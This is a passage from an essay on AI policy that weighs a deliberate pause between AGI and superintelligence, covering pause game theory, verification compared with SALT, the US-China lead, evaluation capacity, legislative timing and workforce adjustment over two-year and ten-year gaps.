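If the harm from a catastrophe only equals the benefit of victory, each state gains by breaking a joint pause. If the harm is four times the benefit, neither state wants to break a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone. Shared fear can therefore sustain an existing agreement, but each state needs to know that the other has really stopped. Trump's view that the winner takes everything makes agreement harder because it raises the value of victory.

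The weak point of a deliberate slowdown is verification. Amodei suggested the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for limiting self-improvement. The New Indian Express points out that SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count, while a data center training a new AI looks from outside like one answering questions. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even inside the companies, evaluators haven't received the full access Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want governments to fund verification technology now, because otherwise their preferred way of slowing down would be impossible when they needed it.

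The United States might be able to slow down somewhat without an agreement. Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, so if American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, the lead would disappear in about 14 months. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods, so an American slowdown would probably slow China too. This is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown would hand China the lead, but a weaker case for stopping altogether, because a long enough halt would use up even a 14-month lead.

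### What two years or ten years would allow

A two-year gap, the longest that Altman's 2026 forecasts imply, would leave time for many tests but little time to act on a serious failure. METR's review of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so evaluators could complete about nine consecutive reviews of one company, finding common faults and checking some of the repairs. Over ten years, they could also watch AGI at work in hospitals and power stations long enough to see rare failures, and developers could abandon an unsafe design and start again. But ten years would also prolong the dangers that don't need superintelligence, such as hacking, and postpone its benefits, including cures that could then come too late for some patients, as one did by a few years for Amodei's father.

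If the gap lasts two years, legislators would have to prepare before it begins. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A US Congress lasts two years, and bills it doesn't pass expire with it. The first SALT arms control talks took about two and a half years. In a two-year gap, a government would have to rely mostly on powers it already had. A ten-year gap would span five Congresses, enough time to pass a law, see where it fails and amend it, and perhaps negotiate a treaty.

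Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed tax incentives, a larger safety net and wage insurance, which makes up part of the income workers lose when they move to a lower-paid job. These would need new laws too. If the gap were two years, most workers would have little chance to adjust to AGI, and a student who began a four-year degree when AGI appeared would be halfway through it when superintelligence arrived.

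A ten-year gap would allow much of the adjustment to happen through retirement. If careers last 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every stage, a quarter of them retire within ten years, but only 5% within two. Employers could therefore shrink the occupation by a quarter over ten years without dismissing anyone, though young people would find few openings.
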